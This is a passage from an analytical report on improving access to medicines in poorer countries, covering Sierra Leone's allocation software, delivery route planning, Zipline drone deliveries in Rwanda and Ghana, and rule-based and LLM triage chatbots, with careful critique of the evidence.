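Before the deployment, Chung and colleagues compared seven methods on past records kept out of the training data. They made the test difficult by setting the central stock of each product at the 25th percentile of past quarters, a level exceeded in three out of every four of those quarters. They report how much less unmet demand the full system left than each alternative. The right-hand column below shows those figures on a common scale.

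| Method | Reduction in unmet demand with the full system | Unmet demand, if the Excel tool = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | none | 2 |
| Same model without decision-aware learning | 5% | 2.1 |
| Division by population | 27% | 2.7 |
| Separate probability curve for each clinic and product | 82% | 11 |
| Three-month average with the optimisation program | 88% | 17 |
| StochOptForest, an earlier decision-aware forest | 92% | 25 |
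| Old Excel tool | 98% | 100 |

The population rule does surprisingly well on its own: it would have cut the Excel tool's unmet demand by about 97 percent. If the full system leaves 2 units unmet for every 100 under the Excel tool, and that is 27 percent less than the population rule leaves, then the population rule leaves 2 / 0.73, or about 2.7. The published percentages are rounded averages, so the true number could be anywhere between about 2 and 3.5, but even 3.5 would be a cut of more than 96 percent.

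The rule divides the stock among the country's 190 chiefdoms, the areas below districts, in proportion to the number of women and children, then splits each chiefdom's share equally among its facilities. It needs a census table but no consumption records or machine learning. The full system still leaves a quarter less unmet demand than this rule does, which is worth having when the software is cheap. But a ministry without data scientists could apparently get most of the improvement with a spreadsheet.

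The real gains may not be so large. The old procedure already took district population into account, so it is odd that a rule based on population did nearly forty times better, and Chung and colleagues don't explain why. The test also uses the Excel tool's own output, which district pharmacists often changed substantially in practice because they thought it didn't match what their facilities needed, and it has to use consumption in place of true demand. Chung and colleagues did not try the population rule in the field, which would have been a very informative comparison.

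### The 2023 deployment

In May 2023 the government chose five of Sierra Leone's 16 districts at random to use the system first: Tonkolili, Falaba, Karene, Kono and Pujehun. The other 11 districts kept the usual procedure. The government had already fixed their amounts, and the system divided the remaining stock among facilities in the five chosen districts. The system covered 36 products, 25 of them medicines and the rest supplies such as gloves and syringes. The presidential election delayed deliveries, and the boxes reached facilities in two of the districts by mid-July and in the other three by the end of July.

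Chung and colleagues designed the software to resemble the old tool. Officials upload a spreadsheet of the central stock and download the proposed amount for each facility, in the format they already know. The system also produces a picking list for warehouse staff that assigns the stock closest to expiry to the larger facilities, where patients are likely to use it in time.

Planners in the capital and in the districts can override any proposal. They did so, for example, when they knew the data was out of date or wanted a bigger reserve of some product. The program gives no value to stock held for the next quarter, so a planner who expects a late shipment has to add a reserve by hand. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, reports that officials had worried that a tool from abroad might take their jobs or leave them responsible if something went wrong. Keeping the final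 say helped win them over, as did weeks of in-person training.

In practice the pharmacists changed little. Chung and colleagues compared the proposals with the pharmacists' documents and the warehouse invoices, and found an overlap of 100 percent in Tonkolili and 89 percent in Pujehun, the lowest of the five districts. They attribute the gaps mostly to problems with logistics and communication. The high overlap is good for the evaluation because it means that the districts used the system. The implications for safety are less clear, because the overlap could be this high whether or not the pharmacists had checked the figures.

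The evaluation compares 312 facilities in the five districts with 746 in the other 11, from the third quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2023. It measures consumption because, if demand stays the same, each extra unit handed out reduces unmet demand by one unit. This reasoning would fail if staff gave medicine to people who didn't need it. Chung and colleagues tested whether staff handed out more when stock was high or held back when it was low, and found no statistically significant evidence of either. Even if their imprecise estimates of these effects were correct, the system would still have raised consumption by 16 percent.

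The main method is synthetic difference-in-differences. The ordinary version subtracts the change in facilities that didn't get the system from the change in those that did, to remove the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as a bad malaria season. This works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the system. The synthetic version makes that more plausible by weighting the comparison facilities so that their combined trend before the deployment matches that of the treated ones. It also gives more weight to the quarters before the deployment that best represent those after it.

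For example, if average consumption rises from 100 to 125 units at the treated facilities and from 90 to 95 in the weighted comparison group, the treated facilities would presumably have reached 105 without the system. They have gained 20 units, or 19 percent of 105. That is also the size of the increase that Chung and colleagues found, and they published the result in *Nature*. The two groups did not differ significantly in the quarters before the deployment. The other versions of the analysis gave similar answers:

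| Version of the analysis | Increase in consumption |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 19% |
| Ordinary difference-in-differences | 21% |
| Only facilities with a neighbour across a district border, within 5, 10 or 15 km | 25%, 30%, 21% |
| Comparison with 26 products the system did not allocate | 18% |
| Missing figures filled in, by three methods | 15%, 21%, 27% |
| Only products with equally complete records in both groups | 18% |
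| Medicines that can replace each other counted together | 18% to 20% |

The comparison with other products is the most useful of these because it doesn't depend on which districts the government happened to draw. The check on missing records also matters because reporting changed greatly for some products. After the deployment, 22 percent of the figures for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin were missing in the five districts, compared with 68 percent in the others.

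Stockouts fell by 4.6 percent, which is not statistically significant. Chung and colleagues say the system wasn't designed to reduce them. That is fair, since the equal-share rule can leave many clinics slightly short, but it also means patients would still often have found a medicine missing.

### Who gained

Consumption rose by 36 percent at the larger facilities, which are hospitals and community health centres. It rose by 10 percent at the smaller health posts, which is too small an increase to distinguish from chance. The government wanted to favour larger facilities. According to *Behind the Paper*, the team's account of the project, the researchers wondered whether rural clinics should come first, but came to agree with the government after finding health posts closed on field visits.

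Favouring larger facilities is sensible for a single quarter, but it may be self-reinforcing. If a health post gets little medicine because few people use it, even fewer people will have a reason to go there, and families who can't afford the trip to a larger facility will lose the most. The results show that the benefit mostly went to places that were already better equipped, but they don't show that use of the smaller posts fell as a result.

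Chung and colleagues also report a 32 percent increase at under-served facilities, defined as those with at least one stockout between 2020 and the deployment. This group includes 811 of the 1,058 facilities, so it isn't limited to the worst supplied. The increase across all facilities was smaller, which implies that the other 247 gained little or even lost. Facilities outside towns gained between 16 and 19 percent, depending on how the researchers defined a town. Urban facilities gained at least as much, but there were too few of them for the increase to be statistically significant.

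### How much the result can bear

The system probably increased consumption, but it is harder to say by how much or which part of it was responsible. It replaced the old division by district with direct allocation to each facility, used cleaner data, and came with training sessions. The five districts made all these changes at once, so the 19 percent is their combined effect. Since the population rule did so well in the test on past data, a much simpler tool that allocated directly to facilities might have produced a large part of the gain.

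The statistical evidence is also weaker than it first appears. The paper's text reports the main result as significant at the 1 percent level, but its table reports the 5 percent level. The estimate and its standard error (0.116 and 0.046) support the table and imply a plausible range of roughly 4 to 34 percent. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the calculation appears to treat each facility as a separate case, while the government randomly selected whole districts. Facilities in one district share a pharmacist, a store and a delivery round, so one lucky quarter in Kono would raise the figures for all its facilities. Repeating the analysis for each of the 4,368 ways to pick five districts out of 16 would show how often chance alone produces such a gap, but the published checks don't include this.

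The percentage depends on how it is calculated. For each product, the researchers measured how far a facility's consumption was from the average, in standard deviations, and then averaged over products. The system raised this score by 0.116. To get 19 percent, they divided the gain by the estimated score without the system. In a separate analysis of how closely districts followed the proposals, they converted an almost identical effect, 0.115, product by product and got 37 percent. For oral rehydration salts, 0.116 standard deviations is about 22 sachets a month at a facility that averages 121, or 18 percent. For oxytocin, which prevents and treats heavy bleeding after childbirth, the same calculation gives about 51 percent.

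Another possible explanation is that the five districts had more medicine to divide. They received what was left after the government had set aside the other districts' stock, and the paper doesn't compare how much each group got per person. Outsiders could check this with the team's public data release, *Data from: Improving access to essential medicines* (2026), which lists what each facility received and what the Excel tool and the new system proposed, though the researchers added random noise to the central stock figures, as their agreement with the government required.

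The data cover only three quarters before the deployment, because the Excel tool dates from mid-2022, and two after it. The paper is inconsistent about whether the national rollout took place in the last of these quarters, the third quarter of 2023, or after it. If the comparison districts were already using the system by then, the true effect is probably larger than the estimate. Because of the donor shortfall, there was no allocation to study in the fourth quarter.

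The study also didn't count deaths or recoveries, though more oxytocin leaving the shelf should mean fewer deaths from bleeding. The researchers estimate that the system costs $5.24 per year of healthy life gained, assuming that each extra unit of medicine has its usual benefit. The estimate includes only the server, at $30 a month for the whole country, and leaves out the researchers' time, the field visits and the training, which grants from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School supported. The running cost is still very low, and a second country could reuse much of the work, since the system needs only data on central stock, expiry dates and monthly consumption.

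The government extended the system to all public facilities later in 2023 and now owns it. The free care programme covers an estimated 2 million women and children, and Penn Today reports that the system now helps to allocate more than 70 products. The published results end in 2023, so it is unknown whether the system still raises consumption. The supply of medicine is also uncertain, because the programme needs about $48.7 million a year (Kamuskay, 2026, *Health Minister Unveils New Free Health Care Medicines for Mothers and Children*) and the ministry still has difficulty paying for enough stock. A new consignment arrived in November 2026, and the government began distributing it to all districts with British support (Kamuskay, 2026, *Sierra Leone Begins Nationwide Distribution of Free Healthcare Medicines*).

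### Measures without AI

In early 2010, up to 30 percent of surveyed facilities in Zambia were out of at least one pack size of artemether-lumefantrine, a standard malaria treatment, even though the national warehouse had plenty. Leung, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Inventory Management on Stock-Outs of Essential Drugs*, reconstructed daily stock levels at 145 facilities from photographs and paper forms. They then built a simulation that closely reproduced the stockouts and suggested that the ordering rules were the cause. The rules relied on average past issues from the storeroom, which lag behind the malaria season, and ignored how much delivery times vary. Several improvements that a USAID project recommended made little difference.

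Allocation rules can be improved without machine learning. In *Inventory Policies for Pharmaceutical Distribution in Zambia*, Gallien, Leung and Yadav (2021) study rules that allow for seasonal demand and uncertain delivery times, and they treat equity between clinics as a goal alongside cost and availability. An earlier abstract by the same researchers, *Improving the Public Distribution of Essential Medicines in Sub-Saharan Africa*, proposed a design combining mobile devices with optimisation, and a simulation suggested that it would make more medicine available and lower the cost of holding stock. Simulation is weaker evidence than deployment in real districts, which the Sierra Leone study has and most others lack. *Taking stock*, the protocol for a study of contraceptive supply in Senegal, lists only two distribution models for essential medicines in sub-Saharan Africa that had been evaluated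 nationally, one in Zambia and one in Zimbabwe.

In many of Malawi's health centres, nursing aides or even security guards looked after the medicine stock. To improve this, the government and the charity VillageReach began training pharmacy assistants in 2013. The course took two years, and students spent part of the second year working at rural health centres. In *Impact of pharmacy worker training and deployment on access to essential medicines*, Babigumira, Lubinga and colleagues (2017) surveyed households near two health centres with assistants and two without, once before the programme and twice after it began. The surveys covered 3,974 children under five who had recently been ill.

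In the first year, the assistants raised the odds that a feverish child got a malaria drug by 74 percent. If 38 percent of the children had been getting the drug before, that would raise the share to about 52 percent. In the second year the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant, and the assistants had no effect on antibiotics or oral rehydration salts in either year. Babigumira and colleagues suggest that the products differed because donors supplied the malaria drugs, while the others mostly came through the government's stores with little outside support. If so, neither a trained assistant nor an allocation program can do much when a store further up the supply chain is empty.

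The Malawi study covered only four health centres, so it is much smaller than the one in Sierra Leone, and the government did not assign the assistants at random. But its measure is closer to what matters, because a household survey can show whether a sick child got the medicine, even if the parents never went to a public facility. Consumption records can't show this, and recorded consumption can rise just because staff keep better records.

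That last problem came up in Kono, later one of the first five districts to use the new system. *Strengthening provision of essential medicines to women and children* (Kahn, Bangura and colleagues, 2019) describes how training and supervision visits there increased the consumption that facilities reported. Chung and colleagues' own training sessions could have had a similar effect, but they argue that facility staff didn't know about the new system, which makes this less likely.

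Kahn and colleagues mainly describe a project at Kono's only hospital. From November 2015, Partners In Health and the health ministry increased the pharmacy and supply staff from 3 to 12, opened two more pharmacies on the wards, and introduced shelves, stock cards and daily counts. The hospital had every essential medicine available throughout the ten-month project. Admissions of mothers and children were 47 percent higher than before the Ebola epidemic, and births at the hospital nearly doubled. The project had no comparison hospital, and the earlier records were too poor to show how often medicines had run out.

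The project cost about $150,000 a year for one hospital, over 400 times the $360 yearly server bill for Sierra Leone's national system. The government supplied about 80 percent of the hospital's medicines and Partners In Health provided the rest, which is a large part of why nothing ran out. Sierra Leone's software, by contrast, only directs existing stock to where patients are more likely to use it, but that is still well worth the server bill.

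Even a good plan depends on delivery. Concern Worldwide's *Last-mile Health Supply Chains in Sierra Leone* describes a 2025 programme that paid for fuel, vehicle repairs and boats and left the planning to district health teams. In two districts, the teams reached 189 facilities within five days at the height of the rainy season. Elsewhere, late fuel and storm-damaged storage delayed deliveries.

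## Planning delivery routes and drone flights

Once officials have decided how much each clinic gets, someone has to plan the trips. This means choosing which vehicle visits which clinics, and in what order, so that every clinic gets its delivery in the least total distance or time. Mathematicians call this the vehicle routing problem. The plan has to account for how much each motorcycle or truck can carry, how many hours an insulated box keeps vaccines cold, when each clinic is open, and which roads flood in the rainy season.

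Route planning is hard because there are so many possible plans. One truck can visit 16 clinics in about 21 trillion different orders. Some methods can find the best plan without checking every order, but they struggle with more than about 50 stops. Most planning software therefore uses quick rules that find a good plan without proving it is the best.

### Combining trips

The savings method, which dates from 1964, is one of the simplest of these rules. It starts with a separate return trip to each clinic and then combines trips. Suppose clinics A and B are each 40 km from the store and 10 km apart. Two separate trips take 80 + 80 = 160 km, while one round takes 40 + 10 + 40 = 90 km. The saving is 70 km, or in general:

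saving = (store to A) + (store to B) − (A to B)

The program calculates this saving for every pair of clinics and joins the pair with the largest first. It then works down the list, skipping any combination that would overload the vehicle or take too long. Suppose a third clinic, C, is 30 km from the store, 20 km from B and 28 km from A. Joining C to B saves 50 km and joining it to A saves 42 km, so the program puts C after B. The round is then 100 km, compared with 220 km for three separate trips.

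At 25 km an hour, with half an hour at each clinic, that round takes five and a half hours. If rain cuts the speed to 15 km an hour, the round takes more than eight hours, which is too long for a normal working day. C then needs its own trip, and the total distance rises to 150 km.

All of this is ordinary optimisation, and machine learning can help estimate its inputs. For example, a model trained on GPS records of earlier trips could predict how long a stretch of road takes to drive after heavy rain, and one trained on satellite images could estimate which roads are passable. The tools that health services have tried in Mozambique and Malawi rely on people to supply this kind of information.

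### Road routes in Mozambique and Malawi

Logisticians in many poorer countries draw their routes by hand, according to TechNet-21's *Route Optimization Tool (RoOT) for distribution of vaccines and health products*. RoOT is a free program that the University of Washington and VillageReach developed with Mozambique's health ministry. Petroianu, Zabinsky and colleagues (2020) explain in *A light‐touch routing optimization tool (RoOT) for vaccine and medical supply distribution* that the ministry rarely used existing planning tools, partly because they were complicated and hard to update. RoOT therefore takes its data from an Excel file. Staff enter the vehicles, the distances, the amount each clinic should get and the time limit for a route, typically eight hours. They choose each road's condition from a menu ranging from "fully paved" to "boat access only" and "not accessible".

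The program first picks a vehicle, favouring large, fast and reliable ones. It then sends the vehicle to whichever clinic has the best combination of a short drive and a safe road, and repeats this until the vehicle is full or out of time. A planner can decide how much weight to give speed and safety. Safety matters because a breakdown or a rough road can spoil or break the vaccines. The program then uses any time it has left to look for better plans.

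In a test on a district with 11 health centres, RoOT's plan scored 8 percent worse than the best possible one after half an hour. The score combines time and risk, so this doesn't mean 8 percent more driving. With 50 stops and a mixed fleet, RoOT did better than an expensive commercial program, and two free programs found no workable plan. One of the free programs also labelled a plan for a smaller district "optimal" even though it left out a health centre, which is a good reason to check that every clinic is on the route before looking at the kilometres saved.

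These tests compared RoOT with other software but not with the routes that staff had drawn by hand, so they don't show how much fuel or time RoOT would save. Ministry staff trained on it in early 2020, but the pandemic interrupted the rollout. Petroianu and colleagues also cite a computer simulation of a redesigned vaccine supply chain in two Mozambican provinces, which cut costs by 40 and 37 percent and raised availability by 27 and 8 percent. Better routes alone would presumably save less than the whole redesign.

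Measured results are available from Malawi, though for laboratory samples rather than medicines. Riders for Health, a non-profit, runs a motorcycle courier service that takes blood and sputum samples from clinics to laboratories and returns the test results. Couriers on fixed schedules often arrive at clinics that have nothing to collect, while samples elsewhere wait for the next visit. Gibson, Deo and colleagues designed a system in which clinic staff use a simple phone menu each day to report how many samples are waiting, and a program plans that day's routes.

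The researchers tested the redesigned sample transport system in three districts of Malawi in 2019, each with 15 to 18 facilities and two couriers. The final paper, *Redesigning Sample Transportation in Malawi Through Improved Data Sharing* (Palamountain, Deo and colleagues, 2023), covers more than 20,000 samples and results. Average transport delays fell by about 25 percent, and the share of unnecessary trips fell by 55 percent. If 40 of every 100 trips had been unnecessary before, 18 would be afterward.

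This is the best field evidence for route planning here, but it comes from only three districts, and the team included a Riders for Health staff member. The gain also came from two changes made together, daily reports and optimised routes, so a dispatcher with a phone and a map might have achieved part of it using the reports alone. Riders for Health's *Knowledge sharing mission as team visit Riders Malawi* describes the system still in use after the trial, in a courier network that now reaches 790 facilities, but doesn't specify how many of them the daily planning covers.

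Planners at Zambia's national medicines agency relied on experience and intuition, and trucks often left partly empty or arrived late. Chemonics' *Optimizing Last Mile Distribution in Zambia* describes a route-planning tool that the contractor introduced to fix this, but the account is weak evidence because Chemonics is describing its own product.

### How an order becomes a flight

A drone largely avoids the routing problem because it flies to one place and comes straight back. It also avoids bad roads. But it carries only a small package, so it can't replace the truck that brings a clinic's stock for the quarter.

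Rwanda hired the American company Zipline in 2016 to fly blood to hospitals. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Rwanda Is Using Drones to Improve Health Care* describes the process. The national blood bank restocks each drone port two or three times a week. A hospital calls or texts an order, and staff at the port pack it and launch the drone in under ten minutes. The drone drops the package by parachute at a fixed spot and returns automatically. About 60 percent of blood deliveries restocked hospitals, and 40 percent were for emergencies.

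In Michigan Public's *They're a world leader in using drones for healthcare* (2026), Zipline's country director said that AI software on board helps the drone deal with wind and find the fastest route. People still decide what to send and where to send it.

Keeping blood at the port also reduces the reserve that hospitals need. Suppose nine hospitals each keep 5 extra units of one blood type in case of unexpected demand, or 45 in all. If demand at each hospital varies independently, a busy week at one will often coincide with a quiet week at another. A shared reserve of 5 × √9 = 15 units then gives about the same protection. The same reasoning applies to medicines that few patients need but no clinic should lack, such as snakebite treatment.

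### What drones changed in Rwanda

Nisingizwe and colleagues (2022) studied 12,733 blood orders that Zipline delivered between March 2017 and the end of 2019. *Facilitators and barriers to blood and blood product accessibility and use*, a review of blood supply in Africa, reports that the average order took 49.6 minutes, including preparation. Drivers took a median of 120 minutes by road. The study's estimate that drones were 79 minutes faster leaves out the time to prepare the drone's order, so the real difference was probably closer to 70 minutes.

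That is still a large improvement, but smaller than the company's description suggests. Zipline's director said that drones can reach any point in Rwanda in under 30 minutes and that the same trip could take seven or eight hours by road. *Using unmanned aerial vehicles (drones) to improve access to blood* reports that the time saved ranged from 3 to 211 minutes across facilities.

*Last-mile Delivery in Health Care*, by Jeon, Lucarelli and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence on how drones affect patients. It covers 39 public hospitals outside the capital, 29 of which started using drones at different times before mid-2020, so the researchers could compare changes at hospitals that had just started with changes at hospitals that had not yet started. Hospitals with drones kept 63 percent fewer red blood cells in stock and wasted 40 percent less. The death rate among women admitted with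 heavy bleeding after childbirth fell by 51 percent, and the rate among trauma patients fell by 30 percent.

Before drones, each hospital averaged about one death a year from bleeding after childbirth. Drones prevented about 0.05 such deaths per hospital per month, or roughly 17 a year across the 29 hospitals. The same calculation gives about 84 fewer trauma deaths a year, but these hospitals also seem to have admitted fewer trauma patients, so drones may not explain the whole decrease.

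Death rates for HIV, respiratory infections and diarrhoea, which rarely require urgent transfusions, did not change significantly. This makes it less likely that the hospitals were simply improving care in general. The size of the effect is less certain. The main analysis gives more weight to hospitals with more patients. If all hospitals are weighted equally, the death rate from bleeding falls by 3.1 percentage points from a starting level of 3.6, which would mean that nearly all these deaths stopped. That seems implausibly large, so it is safer to rely on the direction of the result than on the exact percentage.

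The improvement was also concentrated in hospitals near the drone ports. In the quarter of hospitals with the shortest flights, the death rate from bleeding fell by about 3 points, while in the quarter with the longest it fell by 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. Hospitals less than 15 minutes away also began to use more platelets and plasma, which Rwandan hospitals can't store themselves. A flight of over half an hour may be fine for restocking but too slow for a patient who is bleeding heavily. *Drones in healthcare logistics* gives the service radius of each Zipline centre in Ghana as about 100 km, which is nearly an hour's flight at the speed Michigan Public reports.

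Jeon and colleagues are more independent than the drone company, but not fully independent. *Technological Innovations for Last-Mile Delivery in Health Care*, the team's research proposal (Song, Lucarelli and Jeon), describes a partnership with the company, and one author of the final paper works for Rwanda's health ministry. Wharton, the business school where most of the team worked, paid for the study.

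Other estimates also show improvements with drone delivery. *Mapping the research landscape of UAV- and eVTOL-enabled emergency medical services* reports that Nisingizwe and colleagues found a 67 percent fall in expired blood. *Effectiveness of zipline's drones' delivery service in improving postpartum hemorrhage (PPH) management* compared 13 Rwandan hospitals before and after drones arrived and found 46 percent fewer deaths from bleeding. The study had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements in maternal care could explain some of the change. It also reports an 11.5-fold reduction in the likelihood of death, which is hard to reconcile with a 46 percent fall in deaths.

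Better roads would also help. In *Leapfrogging for Last-mile Delivery in Health Care*, an earlier version of the Rwandan study, Jeon, Lucarelli and colleagues (2022) found that drones improved stock management and health beyond what paved roads achieved. But paved roads also carry patients. Michigan Public reported on a Rwandan woman who was bleeding heavily while nine months pregnant. Drones delivered blood for her within minutes, but only after she had spent three hours getting to a doctor, including two in an ambulance travelling about ten miles.

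### What drones changed in Ghana

In Ghana, Zipline also carries vaccines and ordinary medicines. IDinsight's *Measuring Zipline’s Impact on Health Access, Availability, and Supply Chain in Ghana* (2022) compared 107 health facilities inside Zipline's service areas with 112 similar ones outside. Over three months, facilities outside the service areas lacked the average product for 45 days, while those inside lacked it for about 40 days, 11 percent fewer. For products that a facility had chosen to stock, the averages were about 14 days outside and 11 days inside.

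With drone delivery, vaccine stockouts were about 3 days shorter than the usual 5, but drones made no clear difference to the total share of days without vaccines or to how often staff sent patients elsewhere because a medicine was missing. The results were better for rare emergencies. Comparison facilities had no treatment in stock for 41 percent of severe malaria cases, and drones cut that share by 26 percentage points. IDinsight calls this a 37 percent decrease, but a drop of 26 points from 41 is a 63 percent decrease.

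IDinsight is an outside evaluator, and the Gates Foundation paid for the study. But Zipline's interests influenced which products the study covered, and facilities weren't assigned to drones at random. The sample had relatively few remote facilities that depended entirely on Zipline, where the effect could be larger. The results suggest that drones help a little with ordinary medicines and matter more when a patient urgently needs an unusual product.

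### What a delivery costs

Ghana's health minister said the country's 2018 contract with Zipline costs $88,000 a month for each of six centres, or $528,000 in all, according to Rainbow Radio's *Ghana pays $528,000 monthly to Zipline under a take-or-pay contract* (2025). "Take-or-pay" means that the government owes the fee even if it orders very little, so the cost per delivery depends mainly on the number of deliveries. The fee, which doesn't cover the medicines, works out at about $98 per flight if a centre makes 30 flights a day and about $29 if it makes 100.

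The minister also cited an audit which found that only 12 percent of the areas served were hard to reach and only 4 percent of deliveries were emergencies. Headlines on the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline quote the minister as saying that 16 percent of flights met the service's core purpose. That figure may be the sum of the other two, which cannot be added because one is a share of areas and the other a share of deliveries. The minister complained that drones had carried condoms, mosquito nets and textbooks. Zipline replied that non-medical deliveries were extremely rare.

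The service may still be worthwhile even if emergencies make up a small share of deliveries, because restocking a remote clinic before it runs out can prevent an emergency. But the low share weakens the case for paying drone prices where a motorcycle could do the job. Ghana's government needs to compare the cost of drone delivery with the cost per delivery by road, which none of these evaluations measured.

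The available estimates of value for money come from models. *Current and potential uses of drones in healthcare delivery in sub-Saharan Africa*, a 2026 review, cites a simulation of maternal health deliveries in Ghana, with an estimated cost of $106.79 per year of healthy life gained. That is about 20 times the estimate for Sierra Leone's allocation software, although the two calculations include different costs.

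### Zipline's expansion

In November 2025 the US State Department announced up to $150 million for drone delivery in five African countries, while cutting other health aid. The money depends on performance and helps build the network, but the governments are supposed to pay for the service. That month, Zipline stopped flying from three of its six centres in Ghana because the government owed it 175 million cedis, as News Ghana's *Zipline Suspends Three Ghana Centres Over Unpaid Government Debt* reported. The debt, about $14.9 million, equals about 28 months of the fixed fee. The closures affected remote communities in three regions.

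Zipline is nevertheless growing quickly. According to allAfrica (2026), it plans at least 20 new centres across Africa within two years and raised $1.5 billion from investors in November 2026, though not specifically for Africa. Nigeria is due to go from 3 centres to 15 by 2028. Côte d'Ivoire has approved an eight-year partnership to go from one centre to ten (Whitehead, 2026, *Côte d'Ivoire Signs Eight-Year Zipline Expansion*). *Zipline inks Côte d’Ivoire deal to expand drone delivery* (Onukwue, 2026) puts the coverage at a third of the population. As of August, a third Rwandan centre, which the US grant pays for, was due to open soon.

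The US money mainly covers construction, but Ghana had trouble paying the monthly bills. A ministry that signs such a contract should plan for what happens if it can't pay. If the flights stopped, hospitals that have cut their blood stocks by nearly two-thirds because a drone can always bring more would be worse off than before.

### How deliveries go wrong

A route plan depends on accurate locations and distances. If someone types a clinic's latitude as 8.14 instead of 8.41, the clinic will be about 30 km out of place on the map. A driver who knows the area will notice, but a drone would drop its package in the wrong place unless someone had checked the site first. Two clinics that look close on a map may also be far apart by road because a river separates them. Petroianu and colleagues describe preparing the table of distances as one of the main challenges in using RoOT.

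Road conditions also change faster than planners update their spreadsheets. Concern Worldwide reports that during the 2025 rains in Sierra Leone, district teams switched between off-road vehicles, motorbikes, canoes and ferries, and met daily to revise their plans. RoOT can't yet plan a trip that combines a truck and a boat. A plan that assumes three working trucks also can't be carried out on a day when only one has fuel.

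Drivers may also ignore the plan, sometimes for good reasons, such as a washed-out bridge that the program doesn't know about. Managers can compare GPS tracks with the planned route and ask the driver about any differences. In Sierra Leone, local chiefs, youth leaders and facility committees checked deliveries against signed waybills. Such checks show whether the medicine reached the clinic, whichever route the driver took.

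Even an organization that can run a delivery system well may not keep running it for long. VillageReach set up monthly vaccine deliveries in the Mozambican province of Cabo Delgado in 2002 and handed them to the local government in 2007. VillageReach took them back in 2010 because of problems under government management, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell.

Finally, good transport can't correct a bad allocation. Routing software can also change allocations without anyone discussing it. When the stock is too small for all the requests, RoOT scales the requests down until they fit, so a clinic that asked for too much may still get more than its share. Drones reduce this problem by letting clinics order supplies as they need them, but only if the central store has the product. During Ghana's dispute over the Zipline contract, a critic quoted by Citi Newsroom (2025) pointed out that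 some medicines had run short because nobody had imported them, which drones couldn't fix.

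## How a triage chatbot sorts patients by urgency

Medicine in a clinic only helps patients who get there in time. Most patients decide on their own when to go, sometimes at night and far from anyone with medical training. A triage chatbot can advise them before they set out, for example to go to hospital now or to see a nurse this week. It can rate a case as less urgent than it is, which is called under-triage, or as more urgent, which is called over-triage.

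### Programs that ask fixed questions

The older design, the symptom checker, asks a series of questions with set answers. In the simplest version, clinicians write the rules. For a child with a fever, the program might first ask whether the child is under two months old. If so, it tells the parent to go to hospital at once. Otherwise it asks whether the child can drink, then whether the child has had a seizure, stopping at any alarming answer.

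A more elaborate version updates probabilities. It starts with how common each illness is among similar patients and revises that figure after every answer, using Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (how often patients with the illness give this answer / how often other patients give it)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 5 of every 100 children with a cough and fever have pneumonia, so the odds are 5 to 95. If fast breathing is four times as common in children with pneumonia as in the others, a parent's report of it raises the odds to 20 to 95, a probability of about 17 percent. If the child's chest also pulls inward with each breath, and that sign is ten times as common in pneumonia, the odds become 200 to 95, or about 68 percent. The program keeps asking the question that should narrow the possibilities most, and stops when the chance of something dangerous is clearly high or clearly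 low.

The 68 percent is too high because the multiplication treats the two signs as separate pieces of evidence, when a child who is struggling to breathe tends to show both. Developers can correct for this with data on real patients, but such data are scarce for rural districts.

A chatbot with fixed questions always gives the same result for the same answers, and a clinician can check every rule. But patients have to fit their complaint into the questions, and 15 questions take 30 text messages, counting the replies.

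Developers also can't just copy the rules that clinics use, because a chatbot can only use what a parent can see and describe. *KinyaMed* (2026), a study of triage in Rwanda's main language, Kinyarwanda, points out that WHO's manual for emergency triage defines its signs by examination, for example by taking the child's hand. The words "phone", "radio" and "SMS" don't appear in the manual's 83 pages.

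### Language models that read free text

An LLM lets patients describe symptoms in their own words, so developers don't have to anticipate every phrasing. The model receives the patient's message along with the developer's written instructions, which often include a list of danger signs. It returns a label such as "emergency", usually with a short reason, and can also draft a reply.

However, LLM chatbots are less predictable. King and colleagues (2026) note that their output varies with phrasing and context, which makes them harder to validate with traditional tests. A chatbot could assign different levels of urgency to two women with the same symptom because one wrote "fits" and the other "shaking".

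The Indian non-profit Noora Health found this design hard to check and revise in practice. Noora trains families in hospitals to look after patients at home, and its nurses then answer more than 50,000 questions a month from them on WhatsApp. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Noora first gave an LLM a list of danger signs and let it decide which messages were emergencies. To understand its mistakes, staff had to read the model's reasoning one message at a time. They also had to run a full new test after every change to the instructions, because a change could cause errors in cases the model had previously got right.

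In June 2026 Noora switched to a system that uses the LLM only to interpret the message:

1. The LLM translates the message into English.
2. It picks out the symptoms from a fixed list of 184, with the help of a table of 745 phrases that patients use for them. It also notes context, such as the stage of pregnancy.
3. A separate program applies rules written by clinicians to decide whether the case is an emergency.

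Under these rules, a seizure is always an emergency. Burning urination during pregnancy is an emergency only if the woman also has a fever, and reduced movement of the baby is an emergency from the second trimester on.

Jagga and colleagues tested several versions on 427 real messages, 147 of which were emergencies. Their published rates work out as follows:

| System | Emergencies missed | False alarms |
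|---|---|---|
| LLM decides, using a list of danger signs | 64 | 44 |
| LLM decides, using the clinicians' rules | 24 | 87 |
| LLM picks out symptoms, separate program applies the rules | 28 | 73 |

Most of the improvement came from writing down how the clinicians decide, which nobody had done before. The difference between the last two systems could easily be chance, so the argument for a separate program is that people can find and correct its errors. In one case, a pregnant woman reported a blood pressure of 167 and the system raised no alarm. The LLM had correctly recorded severe hypertension, but the rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk, so the clinicians needed to widen it. In another case, a woman asked a hypothetical question about swelling on an unborn baby's lungs, and the LLM recorded that the mother had trouble breathing, an error that no change to the rules would have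 fixed.

The separate program raises the cost of messages by about half, from roughly $30 to $47 a month for 50,000 messages, before translation. Jagga and colleagues call this a genuine obstacle to growth, but the increase is tiny compared with nurses' wages. A bigger weakness is that the system can't recognise an emergency that no rule covers. Unlike a nurse, it also doesn't ask for missing details.

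### Basic phones and mixed languages

Many patients write very differently from the text LLMs learn from. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) studied WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal health organisation. About 83 percent of the Hindi messages and 73 percent of the Telugu ones used Roman letters instead of the language's own script, with improvised spelling. One woman wrote "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", which asks what to do and avoid in the eighth month. GPT-4o labelled this too vague to classify, although it correctly handled a similar question in Marathi script.

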